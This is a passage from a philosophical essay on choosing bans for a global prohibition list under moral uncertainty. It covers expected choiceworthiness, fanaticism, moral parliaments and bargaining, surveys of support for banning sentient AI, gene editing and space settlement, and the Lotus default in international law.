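Harman thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In one of her examples, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to a speaker who says that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong, he has a 10% credence that this is true. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires him to break his promise. Harman says he should teach her anyway. If he refused, he would be mistreating her because she is female, and she could rightly resent it.

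Harman's main argument is about blame. If people's moral credences determined what they ought to do, then someone completely certain of a false morality would be acting as he ought to and would deserve no blame. But a Mafia member who kills innocent people is to blame even if he believes that loyalty requires it. She concludes that what people ought to do usually depends on which morality is true and on what they believe about the facts, not on how confident they are in rival moralities.

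This would still leave some reasons for caution, because Harman accepts that factual doubts matter. In another of her examples, a police officer at a shooting range thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets, and Harman agrees that the officer shouldn't shoot. Some of the uncertainty about digital minds is also factual. If the 10% is the chance that a program feels agony, and if it is in fact wrong to inflict agony on any being that can feel it, then Harman's view supports caution there too. The chance that a space colony sets off a galactic disaster is also factual. But if the 10% is the chance that altering human nature is a grave wrong in itself, Harman would say that only the truth of that claim matters, not the designers' credence in it.

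Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies that someone who doesn't know which morality is true can't simply decide to follow the true one. The best she can do is consider how likely each view is to be right, which is not the same as how confident she is in it. Sepielli thinks the probability that women have a "proper role" that excludes driving is about zero, whatever Bob believes, so on this account Bob has no reason to break his promise.

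Harman anticipated a similar reply, in which only well-justified credences count. She answered that a member of the Mafia might have good grounds for his moral beliefs, if he learned them from people he had reason to trust, and still be to blame for killing. Her objection is strong if the aim is to decide whom to blame, but it matters less to people deciding which bans to include on a prohibition list. Telling them to follow the true morality won't settle their dispute, because each bloc believes it already does.

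But Sepielli's answer makes it harder to keep the list neutral. He dismisses the claim about women because he thinks morality is about things like pleasure, pain and autonomy, not anyone's proper role. A designer who agreed with him might give almost no weight to a Catholic objection to enhancement, but take very seriously the possibility that a computer program can suffer. Anyone who uses expected choiceworthiness to choose bans has to make judgments like these. The resulting list depends on treating some disputed moral views as more likely to be true than others, so the designer gives up neutrality of justification.

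## When the ban itself is seen as a catastrophe

In the worked case for hedging, a mistaken ban on digital minds counted as a loss of 50 and a mistaken permission as a loss of 1,000. Many people with a permissive outlook would say that 50 is far too low, because they believe humanity would lose most of the good the future could contain if it never created digital minds or never settled space. Designers who hedge against the restrictive view being right also have to hedge against this one.

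### What a permanent ban could forfeit

Bostrom (2003) made an influential estimate of the loss in *Astronomical Waste*. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars. Engineers with advanced nanotechnology might run 10^42 computer operations per second around each star, and a human brain performs about 10^17. The supercluster could therefore support 10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 fewer for each second of delay. For readers who doubt that computers could run people, he also made an estimate for biological humans. With 10^10 of them around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

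On these figures, a ban on digital minds would prevent nearly as many lives as a ban on leaving Earth. If people settled the whole supercluster in biological bodies, the population would be only one part in a million billion of what it could have been with digital minds.

But Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would lose at most about 1% of the well-being they could support. Reducing the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would outweigh that loss. By the same reasoning, if a ban delayed settlement by a century and made it one percentage point safer, the gain would be about 100,000 times the loss.

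A permanent ban on leaving the solar system would fit Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, even if everyone who stayed behind lived well, because it would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers who use the phrase usually mean the loss from failed expansion, not from delay. For someone who accepts Bostrom's argument, whether the enforcer could ever lift a ban matters much more than how strict it is.

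Bostrom also considers a utilitarian who has duties mainly to people who exist now or will exist, and who doesn't see it as a loss when a possible person never comes into existence. She could still oppose these bans if there were even a 1% chance that people alive today would benefit from future technology, which might expand their minds and give them billions of subjective years. She would have to balance safety against speed, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives gain nothing. A ban on enhancement might worry her most, since it could rule out the treatments that would keep people alive until then.

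The argument assumes that the future lives would be worth living. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, because a civilization able to settle galaxies could probably provide decent conditions. People who fear that companies would create digital minds to exploit them don't accept this assumption. If most of the 10^38 lives were miserable, the same multiplication would imply that permission, rather than the ban, would be the catastrophe.

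### A small credence in an enormous loss

Suppose the designers keep their 10% credence that creating digital minds is a catastrophe but split the other 90% into 85% credence that a ban would waste something of modest value and 5% that it would forfeit most of the future. These numbers are also invented.

| View | Credence | Loss if allowed | Loss if banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating digital minds is a catastrophe | 10% | 1,000 | 0 |
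| A ban is a modest waste | 85% | 0 | 50 |
| A ban forfeits most of the future | 5% | 0 | 5,000 |
| **Expected loss** | | **100** | **292.5** |

Permission now wins easily, although the ban won when the designers treated it as a modest waste across the whole 90%. Most of the ban's expected loss, 250 out of 292.5, comes from a view they give a 5% chance of being right. A credence of about 1.1% in that view would have been enough for permission to win.

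The restrictive side can respond in the same way. If the designers move one percentage point of credence from the middle view to the belief that permission would cause a loss of 50,000, the expected loss from permission rises to 600, and banning again has the lower expected loss. Someone could then describe an even worse result of banning, and so on.

This is the problem of *fanaticism*. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, explains that a decision theory is fanatical if it lets tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs dominate people's choices. In the standard example, Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks a woman for her wallet and promises an astronomical amount of good in return. He is almost certainly lying, but if the amount is large enough, maximizing expected value requires her to hand over the wallet. A moral theory can have the same effect. If someone has a credence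 of one in 10^20 in the view that missing out on 10^38 lives is a loss, the expected loss is still 10^18 lives per century, over 100 million times the number of people alive today.

Infinite stakes make the problem worse. Suppose one creed teaches that a person who enhances her body forfeits eternal life, and another teaches that a person who refuses to do so forfeits it. Anyone with some credence in both faces an infinite expected loss either way, so the calculation has no answer. She could choose whichever option gives her the better chance of avoiding infinite loss, but then she would have to ignore every finite consequence, however terrible, which Baker finds intolerable.

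One proposed remedy is to cap how much can be at stake. Baker replies that some plausible moral theories have no cap. For a utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being, one more happy orphan adds the same value no matter how many others there are. Even a designer who only suspects that this utilitarian is right faces the problem again.

Fanaticism may not be a mistake. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but devotes nearly all her time and money to relieving their suffering, because about 10^19 of them are alive at any moment. Her behavior seems wrong to many people. But the case for taking digital minds seriously is also that people should act on a possibility they may doubt, because so many beings could be affected. The two cases differ in how small the credence is, and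 nobody has found an obvious place to draw the line.

### Giving each theory an equal say

*Normalization* is meant to limit fanaticism by putting all theories on a common scale, so that no theory gains influence by assigning bigger numbers. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) compare several versions. *Range normalization* makes the distance between the best and worst options the same under every theory. *Variance normalization*, which they tentatively prefer, makes the spread of values around their average the same under every theory.

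In a choice between a ban and permission, either method shrinks the losses of 1,000, 50 and 5,000 to one unit each, so permission wins by 90% to 10%. If the restrictive view had 60% credence, the ban would win. Neither a ban nor silence is the default, so the side with more credence wins.

Normalizing each decision separately can lead to cycles, in which the designers should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. It also ignores any difference in how much the decision matters. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore prefer to normalize over all the decisions a person might face. A theory can then have more influence on a decision that is unusually important under that theory, and less on others.

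As a simplified example, suppose the people who hold each view have one unit of concern to divide among digital minds, enhancement and space. People with a restrictive view put 0.9 on digital minds. People who think any ban is a modest waste divide theirs equally, and believers in a vast future put 0.8 on space and 0.1 on each of the other two. If the designers' credences in these views are 30%, 65% and 5%, respectively, support for banning digital minds is 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27, and opposition is 0.65 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.22. The ban passes even though the designers are 70% confident that it is a mistake. It would fail if their credence in the restrictive view were 10%.

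The result can depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose someone proposes a third option, a law that requires companies to torment digital minds. People with a restrictive view consider this 100 times as bad as permission, so range normalization shrinks their gap between a ban and permission from 1 to 0.01. If everyone else thinks the new law is no worse than a ban, their gap stays at 1, and permission wins even if the restrictive view has 60% credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that designers can prevent this by leaving out of the normalization any option that is worse than some other option under every theory. That would exclude the torment law, because everyone prefers permission to it.

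Baker's more basic complaint is that normalization avoids fanaticism only by making the method insensitive to stakes. People turned to expected choiceworthiness because it seemed wrong to risk a catastrophe to avoid a modest waste. If every theory gets the same total influence whether it concerns ten lives or 10^38, much of that reason no longer applies.

### A parliament of moral theories

Bostrom (2009) suggested another approach, in which a person who is unsure about morality imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain, trade votes and propose compromises, and she does what they decide. Bostrom called this a metaphor, not an exact answer. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

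In Newberry and Ord's preferred version, delegates negotiate as if a lottery will choose the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small party then has something to offer, because every vote it gives up lowers the chance of a result that others dislike. But after the vote, the option with the most votes wins, so an option with very little support can't win by luck. This method works only because the delegates are imaginary and never find out that the lottery isn't real.

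In the worked case, the parliament would have 10 delegates who want a ban, 85 who mildly oppose one and 5 who think it would be a disaster. If a ban and permission are the only options, permission wins 90 to 10. But a delegate could propose a license for developers who can show that their digital minds are doing well. Each group would then compare the license with the lottery it expects if talks fail.

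| Delegates | Expected loss from the lottery | Loss from the license |
|---|---|---|
| 10 who want a ban | 90% × 1,000 = 900 | 100 |
| 85 who think a ban a modest waste | 10% × 50 = 5 | 4 |
| 5 who think a ban a disaster | 10% × 5,000 = 500 | 200 |

All three groups prefer the license, and nobody has to compare one theory's losses with another's. Assigning larger values to outcomes also doesn't give a theory more delegates, so fanaticism is much less of a threat.

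The parliament has no default in favor of permission, since delegates fall back on a lottery in which both sides have a chance. But somebody has to decide which proposals come to a vote, and Newberry and Ord leave this to common sense. The parliament can also choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Newberry and Ord think such cycles may be close to unavoidable, citing Nick Beckstead's finding that any method for handling uncertainty gives too much weight to tiny chances of huge gains, gives them too little, or produces inconsistent choices.

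A real assembly that copied this method would lose the incentive to compromise that the imaginary lottery creates. If the 85 delegates knew that the most popular option would win, they could vote for permission and lose nothing, so they would have no reason to accept a license that leaves them 4 worse off. To keep that incentive, a global body would have to hold a real lottery and accept that a ban supported by a tenth of its members might sometimes become law everywhere.

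### Bargaining and the return of the default

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the parliament with a formal model from economics, in which moral theories bargain as people do. The mathematician John Nash proposed a way of predicting or recommending the outcome of such a bargain. Adapted to moral uncertainty, it selects the option a that maximizes

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × …

where uᵢ(a) is the value of the option under theory i, pᵢ is the credence in that theory, and dᵢ is the value of the *disagreement point*, which is what happens if the bargainers reach no agreement. Only options that are at least as good as the disagreement point under every theory are eligible. Multiplying a theory's values by a positive number doesn't change the answer, so the method needs no exchange rate between theories.

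When people bargain, the disagreement point is usually what would actually happen if they failed to agree, such as a strike or a war. When one person weighs theories, nothing happens if the theories "fail to agree", so she has to choose a disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several, including the worst available result for each theory, a lottery among the theories' top-ranked options, and doing nothing.

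The worst-case disagreement point treats a ban and permission alike. With only these two options, the solution is a lottery weighted by credence, so the worked case gives a 10% chance of a ban and a 90% chance of permission, however high the stakes are for either side. If the disagreement point is instead doing nothing, which for a global enforcer means leaving the ban off the list, then any chance of a ban is worse than disagreement under the permissive theories. Permission is then the only eligible result, even at 99% credence in the restrictive view. If a ban is in force until the bargainers agree to lift it, the restrictive theory blocks every change in the same way.

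The table below compares the methods on a choice between a ban and permission. In the last column, the restrictive view has 60% credence, the view that a ban is a modest waste has 35%, and the view that a ban forfeits most of the future still has 5%.

| Method | Restrictive view at 10% | Restrictive view at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Permission | Ban |
| Normalization | Permission | Ban |
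| Moral parliament | Permission | Ban |
| Bargaining from the worst case | 10% chance of a ban | 60% chance of a ban |
| Bargaining from silence | Permission | Permission |
| Bargaining from an existing ban | Ban | Ban |

Bargaining from silence gives the same result as a unanimity rule with permission as the default. A designer who offered this bargaining as an impartial compromise between theories would bring back the arrangement that people with restrictive outlooks were complaining about.

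A bad enough disagreement point can also let an unlikely theory win outright. Suppose that if talks fail, there is no enforcer and war follows. On the permissive theory's scale, war is worth 0, a list with the contested ban 95 and a list without it 100. On the restrictive theory's scale, war is worth 0, a list without the ban 10 and a list with it 100. With 90% credence in the permissive theory and 10% in the restrictive one, the Nash product is about 95 for the list with the ban and 79 for the list without it, and no lottery between the two does better. The ban wins because the permissive side would gain much more from any agreement than from getting its way on this one question.

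The weighted lottery has a different problem. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine someone with 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90% credence that she must not. Her choice can't be divided. They think she clearly shouldn't push him, but a lottery weighted by credence would give him a one-in-ten chance of being killed. They find division in proportion to credence more attractive for things that can be divided, such as donations to charity. Galaxies could be divided this way, but a decision to allow or forbid the first digital mind could not.

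Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, partly because bargaining's answers depend on whether someone considers decisions separately or together.

### Admitting every ban a major tradition calls vital

Designers could try to avoid these calculations with an *inclusive admission rule*, which would add a ban to the list if any major tradition considers its absence catastrophic. No major tradition would then have to accept an omission it sees as a catastrophe.

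This inclusive rule replaces unanimity's bias against bans with a bias toward them. A ban passes whether one tradition in ten supports it or nine do. Barrett and Schmidt describe public reason liberalism and the study of moral uncertainty as two very different research programs that grew out of moral disagreement. An inclusive rule addresses the concern about being badly wrong that is found in the study of moral uncertainty, but it gives up the liberal promise that nobody will live under a ban supported only by a creed they reject.

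The inclusive rule also requires somebody to decide which traditions are major. If the threshold were 100 million followers, a church with 90 million would have no say, but it could impose its bans on the whole world by merging with a church of 20 million. The short list needs the same decision, because only major value systems can veto a ban. But a tradition recognized by mistake could only keep bans off the short list, whereas under the inclusive rule it could impose them on everyone.

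A better reply is to drop the threshold and weight each tradition in proportion to its support. Newberry and Ord note that it makes no difference whether utilitarians have 90 delegates in one party or nine in each of ten parties that agree on the question. Splitting a theory with a weight of 0.3 into three identical theories weighted 0.1 each also changes nothing in the bargaining formula, because the exponents still sum to 0.3. Traditions would then have nothing to gain by merging or splitting. The weights would still be contentious, since a tradition's number of followers isn't the probability that it is right.

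Traditions would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate. A bishop or party leader who thinks a practice is merely regrettable could get it banned worldwide by calling it catastrophic, and nobody outside the tradition could check whether the claim was sincere. Better mathematics won't remove this incentive. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on normalization, notes that no normalization method that avoids both dictatorship and needless waste is immune to lying.

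The best answer is to make each tradition give up influence on some bans to gain it on others. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, a theory gets no extra delegates for treating every question as an emergency, and its delegates use up bargaining power on questions they could have conceded. A global body could give each tradition 100 points to spend on proposed bans. A tradition that called five practices catastrophic would have an average of only 20 points for each, while one that cared about a single practice could spend all 100 on it. Leaders could no longer win every dispute by using stronger language, though they could still bluff about which bans they valued most or save their points for close votes.

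Without a limit like this, bans would accumulate. If ten traditions each demanded three different bans, the list would have 30, and each tradition would live under 27 it never asked for. An outlook that wanted all 30 would get everything it wanted without persuading anyone, just as an outlook that wants no bans does under unanimity. The risk of a disastrous mistake would also grow. If each ban independently had a 1% chance of forfeiting most of the future, the chance that at least one of the 30 would do so would be about 26%.

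Negotiating over the whole list at once would help. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. She is evenly split between utilitarianism, under which the donation matters much more than the killing, and common-sense morality, under which the killing matters much more. If she bargains over each decision separately, she flips a coin for each, and the expected value is 0 under both theories on a scale from −10 to 10. If she considers them together, she can refuse to kill and give the money to preventing extinction, which scores 9 under both.

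Traditions could trade bans on a list in a similar way. One that cared deeply about digital minds and only a little about enhancement could give up its demand for a ban on enhancement in return for support on digital minds. Most traditions would then keep only the bans that mattered most to them. But the result would depend on which questions the negotiators included, and Newberry and Ord warn that negotiating every decision at once would be too complex to carry out.

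Some demands can't appear on the same list. Someone who values 10^38 potential lives could call it catastrophic to let anyone obstruct the settlement of space, while someone who fears galaxies full of suffering could call it catastrophic to let settlement proceed. An enforcer can't both protect the probes and destroy them. One reply is to admit only bans on a fixed set of risky acts, such as launching a probe or switching on a digital mind. These bans would never conflict, because anyone could obey them all by doing none of the acts. But the rule would favor restrictive outlooks by design, because it could never protect those who want space settled from the catastrophe they fear, an empty universe that results from inaction.

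A more balanced reply is to look for something both sides prefer to a standoff. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe Jane, who is torn between total utilitarianism, on which she should fund a fertility program that adds two births, and anti-natalism, on which she should fund contraception that prevents two. If she splits her savings, the effects cancel out. Supporters of both views would rather she spend everything on malaria nets than split it, although neither group would choose nets on its own. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant think she should buy the nets. Similarly, people who want the galaxies full and people who want them empty might both accept a ban on tormenting whoever ends up living there. That works only if both sides have some concern for the settlers' welfare. Someone who objects to settlement because she thinks humanity has no right to the stars would gain little from this ban, so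 the other side would have to offer her something unrelated to space.

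## Surveys of who supports these bans

The earlier example with four groups assumed that 60% of the world supports each contested ban. Pollsters have measured real support, though mostly in the United States. Their results are relevant to the objection because a default that favors a small minority is harder to defend than one that favors half of humanity, but they can't show whether a ban is justified.

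### Digital minds

For the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) asked 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 whether they agreed with the statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in ..." They defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. About 58% agreed. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus had expected about 24%, according to the Sentience Institute, the research group that runs the survey.

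Support has risen since then. It was 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024, when the institute surveyed 1,099 adults (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). The increase since 2021 is larger than sampling error would explain. The institute repeated the survey in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no result for this question, so the 2024 figure is the most recent.

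These percentages leave out everyone who answered "No opinion," about 15% of people on questions of this kind in 2021. Including them lowers support in 2021 from 58% to about 49% of all adults. If the same share answered "No opinion" in 2024, support that year would fall from 66% to about 56%.

The result also depends on who answers. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues put the same question to 1,510 Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 57% supported the ban. The Prolific participants were more liberal, less religious and more familiar with AI than the main sample. But these and other measured differences explained only about 8% of the gap between the two samples on an index that combines this question with two about enhancement.

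Another survey found much less support. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. Each person saw seven of 14 statements about AI systems with "subjective experience," meaning systems that perceive and feel things from their own point of view. As a result, 383 members of the public and 264 researchers responded to the statement that governments should ban such systems.

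| | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public | 31% | 41% | 28% |
| AI researchers | 15% | 66% | 19% |

Excluding neutral and unsure respondents raises public support only to 43%, compared with the 57% that Pauketat and colleagues found on Prolific a few months later. Dreksler and colleagues also recruited the public through Prolific, so the type of sample can't explain much of the difference. Question design probably explains more. Pauketat and colleagues used the AIMS scale, which has no neutral midpoint, so anyone with an opinion has to lean toward support or opposition. Dreksler and colleagues offered a midpoint, and many of the people who considered a ban also considered milder measures such as regulation. Someone who is worried about sentient AI may agree to a ban if it is the only measure offered.

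The public and the researchers disagree about a ban even though their forecasts are similar. The median researcher put the chance that AI will have subjective experience by 2100 at 70%, and the median member of the public at 60%. Better evidence about when such systems will arrive therefore probably wouldn't end the dispute. The researchers' answers may not represent their whole field, since only 6% of those invited took part, although the invitation didn't reveal the topic beyond AI.

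Less is known about what specialists in digital minds would forbid. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of these specialists by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad as broadly consistent with the view that AI is unlikely to have subjective experience now but may have it later. People who hold that view could support or oppose a ban.

Only 13% of the public and 11% of the researchers agreed that governments should do nothing about these systems, now or in the future. About two-thirds of the public wanted immediate regulation, while the researchers split almost evenly on that. These results support the earlier suggestion that few people want no rules on digital minds. However, people who want their own government to regulate such minds might still be content with a global list that leaves the subject to each country.

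### Why people want the ban

The moral case for banning digital minds rests mainly on the danger that they would suffer, but that doesn't seem to be why most Americans support a ban. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who favored bans on sentient AI and on merging humans with machines were no more concerned about the welfare of AIs than other people were, but were more likely to see AI as a threat. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

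Gaus would not object to people supporting the same law for different reasons, but their reasons affect which versions of the ban they would accept. In 2021, fewer Americans supported a global ban on making sentient AIs work without their consent than supported a ban on creating digital minds, even though a narrow ban on mistreatment might seem easier to pass. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people may not have thought "consent" could apply to a machine.

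Most people also don't hedge the way the moral-uncertainty argument recommends. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI has subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% among the public and 65% among researchers, whereas a 10% credence in catastrophe was enough in the worked case for a ban. Designers who followed that argument would act on a probability that most people consider too low to matter.

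### Enhancing humans

Opinion on genetic enhancement depends heavily on its purpose. In April and May 2018, the Pew Research Center asked 2,537 American adults whether different uses of gene editing in babies were appropriate or "taking medical technology too far." *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* (Funk and Hefferon, 2018) reports that 72% thought it appropriate to change an unborn baby's genes to treat a serious disease or condition the baby would have at birth. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that 60% accepted editing to reduce a baby's lifetime risk of serious disease, but only 19% accepted it to make a baby more intelligent.

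Support for medical uses of gene editing varied widely with religious commitment. According to OC Catholic, 57% of Americans with high religious commitment approved of treating a condition present at birth, compared with 82% of those with low commitment. For reducing the risk of later disease, the figures were 46% and 73%. A global ban on all gene editing of embryos would therefore go further than many religious Americans want.

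Many more people disapproved when the purpose was to raise intelligence. Christianity Today (2018) reported that 91% of white evangelicals and 81% of Black Protestants thought this went too far. It also reported that high religious commitment predicted a person's views after Pew controlled for other characteristics, but being evangelical did not.

*Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally* (Funk, Tyson and colleagues, 2020) reports that Pew found the same gap between treatment and enhancement abroad, in a survey of more than 32,000 people in 20 countries between late 2019 and early 2020. Across those countries, a median of 70% accepted gene editing to prevent serious illness at birth, and a median of 14% accepted it to make a baby more intelligent, according to Courthouse News. Christianity Today (2020) notes that believers were less supportive of the technology than non-religious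 people, and that this gap was widest in the United States. American polls, taken as a guide to other countries, may therefore overstate how much religion divides people there.

Pew did not ask about a ban in any of these questions. The Sentience Institute did in a 2023 supplement to its AIMS survey, though about machines rather than genes. It reports that 71% of Americans supported a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans" and 72% supported one on "robot-human hybrids." The institute did not define either term for respondents. It presumes they were imagining something from science fiction, but a person with an AI-powered hearing aid or prosthetic limb could fit either description. The 71% is therefore weak evidence of public support for banning any particular technology.

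### Settling space

No poll appears to ask whether anyone should forbid the settlement of space. The closest question comes from YouGov, which asked Americans whether forming a colony on the moon is generally a good or a bad idea. Overall, 26% said it was a good idea, 35% said it was a bad one and 39% weren't sure. Among men, 37% said it was a good idea, compared with 15% of women.

A different question got a warmer response. In Ipsos' *Americans express pride in U.S. space program* (2026), a poll from early April, 59% said it was strategically important for the United States to establish a long-term presence on the moon. Someone who thinks a colony is a bad idea might still want her own country to have a base there before a rival does. Crewed missions are popular too. In the same poll, Americans said by 62% to 34% that the benefits of sending people into space are worth the costs, as Edwards-Levy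 notes in *Would you go to the moon?*

Support for going to Mars also seems to have grown. When NASA still planned to return to the moon by 2024, Gallup found that 53% favored landing an astronaut on Mars. In a 2025 poll, 65% supported missions to Mars, according to The Independent's *Growing number of Americans want astronauts to visit Mars*, though the two polls may have worded the question differently.

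All these polls are about the moon and Mars, but the dispute over the prohibition list is mostly about other stars and galaxies. Many people see even the nearer colonies as a distant prospect. When the Napolitan News Service (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters in June, 35% thought it likely that humans would have colonies on the moon or Mars within 50 years. A voter who opposes a moon base because of its cost to taxpayers might not object if a private group paid for its own voyage to another star.

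### Disapproving of an act and wanting to forbid it

Someone can think an act is wrong without wanting a government to stop it. Dreksler and colleagues ran one of the few surveys that measure both views. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, but only 31% agreed that governments should ban it. Among researchers, the figures were 17% and 15%.

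The gap between disapproval and support for a ban matters most for gene editing, where Pew measured only disapproval. In 2018, about 80% of Americans disapproved of editing a baby's genes for intelligence. If support for a ban were again three-quarters as high as disapproval, it would be about 60%. This is a rough guess, because people may be more willing to forbid what parents do to a child than what a company does to a machine.

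A worldwide ban requires more enforcement than a national one. The AIMS statements describe the ban as "global" but don't specify who would enforce it. A respondent who pictures a treaty might feel differently about a ban enforced by a machine that could inspect every computer on Earth and overpower any army that resisted.

These questions also don't mention a ban's drawbacks, such as the medical treatments that a ban on enhancement might rule out, so nobody knows how much support would remain if they did. In Pew's 2018 survey, 72% of Americans accepted gene editing to treat a condition present at birth, but only 33% thought it would be appropriate if developing the technique meant testing it on human embryos. Mentioning a moral drawback reduced support for the technology, and mentioning a ban's drawbacks could reduce support for the ban in the same way.

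Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In the 2023 supplement, 71% of Americans supported government regulation to slow AI down, but when the question asked about opposition instead, 37% opposed it, leaving at most 63% in support. The average of 71% and 63% is 67%, four points below the first figure. If the statements about bans had a similar bias, true support for banning AI-enhanced humans would also be about 67%.

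Dreksler and colleagues warn that people's answers may be unstable because many had probably not thought about these subjects before the survey. In late 2024, 66% of Americans with an opinion supported a ban on sentient AI, while 35% thought sentient AI was possible, 25% thought it was impossible and 40% weren't sure. Some may have supported the ban because they saw no harm in forbidding something they thought could never exist.

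### Which bans would pass

The table below shows how each ban would fare if the surveys were votes. The middle columns use American opinion because there is no comparable international survey on digital minds, AI-enhanced humans or space. The last column shows whether a majority in every country would support the ban.

| Proposed ban | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Every country |
|---|---|---|---|
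| Sentient AI | Yes in Pauketat and colleagues, no in Dreksler and colleagues | Too close to call in the first, no in the second | Unknown |
| AI-enhanced humans | Yes | Narrowly | Unknown |
| Gene editing for intelligence | Probably | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Gene editing to treat disease | No | No | No |
| Settling space | Probably not | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

Whether a ban on sentient AI would pass depends on how the vote is set up. Support was 66% in late 2024, with a margin of error of about three points, so it could fall on either side of a two-thirds threshold (66.7%). If people with no opinion counted as votes against, the ban would fall well short of two-thirds, and whether it won a simple majority would depend on their number. The ban might lose altogether if the ballot also offered regulation.

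On space, 35% of adults called a moon colony a bad idea, or 57% of those who had an opinion. If all of them supported a ban, it could pass a vote that ignored the undecided, but it would not have the support of a majority of all adults.

A two-thirds rule might therefore admit a ban on AI-enhanced humans while excluding one on sentient AI, even though the moral arguments give more support to the ban on sentient AI. The bans that a popular vote would admit are not necessarily those that would prevent the most harm.

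Requiring every country to agree would defeat most of these bans. A ban on settling space would fail if the American government followed its voters, most of whom want a lasting presence on the moon. A ban on gene editing for intelligence has the best chance, since few people approve of such editing in most of the countries Pew surveyed. But Pew's figure is a median, so approval could be much higher in some of those countries. Pew also surveyed only 20 countries, and a government might refuse a ban even if its people supported it.

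Only a small minority would allow editing babies for intelligence, and it seems that only a minority would allow AI-enhanced humans, so leaving those bans off the list favors the minority view. A clear majority would allow editing babies to treat disease. Opponents of a ban on sentient AI are a minority or a plurality of the American public, depending on the survey, but a large majority of the AI researchers whose field the ban would restrict.

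## International treaties: what consensus left out, and what happened when contested bans went in

Governments have dealt with contested bans many times with no one to enforce them. They negotiate a text, vote on it under a rule for what gets included, and fall back on a default if the text fails. In several cases, they had to choose between banning more and getting more countries to sign.

### What a state may do when the law has no rule

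In August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, and eight people on the Turkish ship died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, Lieutenant Demons. The two countries took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. France argued that only French courts could try Demons, and asked for 6,000 Turkish pounds in compensation.

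In the 1927 Lotus case, the Permanent Court of International Justice split six to six, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The Court found no rule against Turkey's prosecution of a French ship's officer and held that Turkey didn't need a rule allowing it. States are bound only by rules they have accepted, the Court reasoned, so "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". Lawyers have since read the judgment as a general principle that a state may do whatever international law does not forbid. A short list of global prohibitions likewise permits by default whatever is left off it.

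The judgment also contains a less often quoted default that runs the other way, under which a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. A country could therefore create digital minds at home without a rule permitting it, but a neighbor would need one to send agents to shut down the laboratory. A minimal enforcer that banned invasion but not digital minds would keep both defaults and make the one against acting on foreign territory much harder to defy.

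States can write a new rule under either default. In a 1958 convention, they agreed that after a collision at sea, only the ship's own country or the accused sailor's own country may prosecute him. This made France's position the law, at least for countries that joined.

The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 2010, after the UN General Assembly asked whether Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia was "in accordance with international law". The Court treated the question as whether international law prohibited the declaration, and concluded that it did not. *Not liking Lotus in Kosovo* (2010) points out that the Court's 44-page opinion never cites the *Lotus* case. Only one of the nine separate opinions discusses it.

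That opinion came from Bruno Simma, a German judge who agreed with most of the Court's reasoning but not with this part. In *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010), he called the Court's approach "an old, tired view of international law". He objected that the Court had treated the absence of a prohibition as permission, as if every act that isn't forbidden were equally lawful. In his view, such acts range from "tolerated", which means only that they are not illegal, to "permissible" to "desirable". The law may also be silent on purpose, because states have not yet decided to regulate something or never will.

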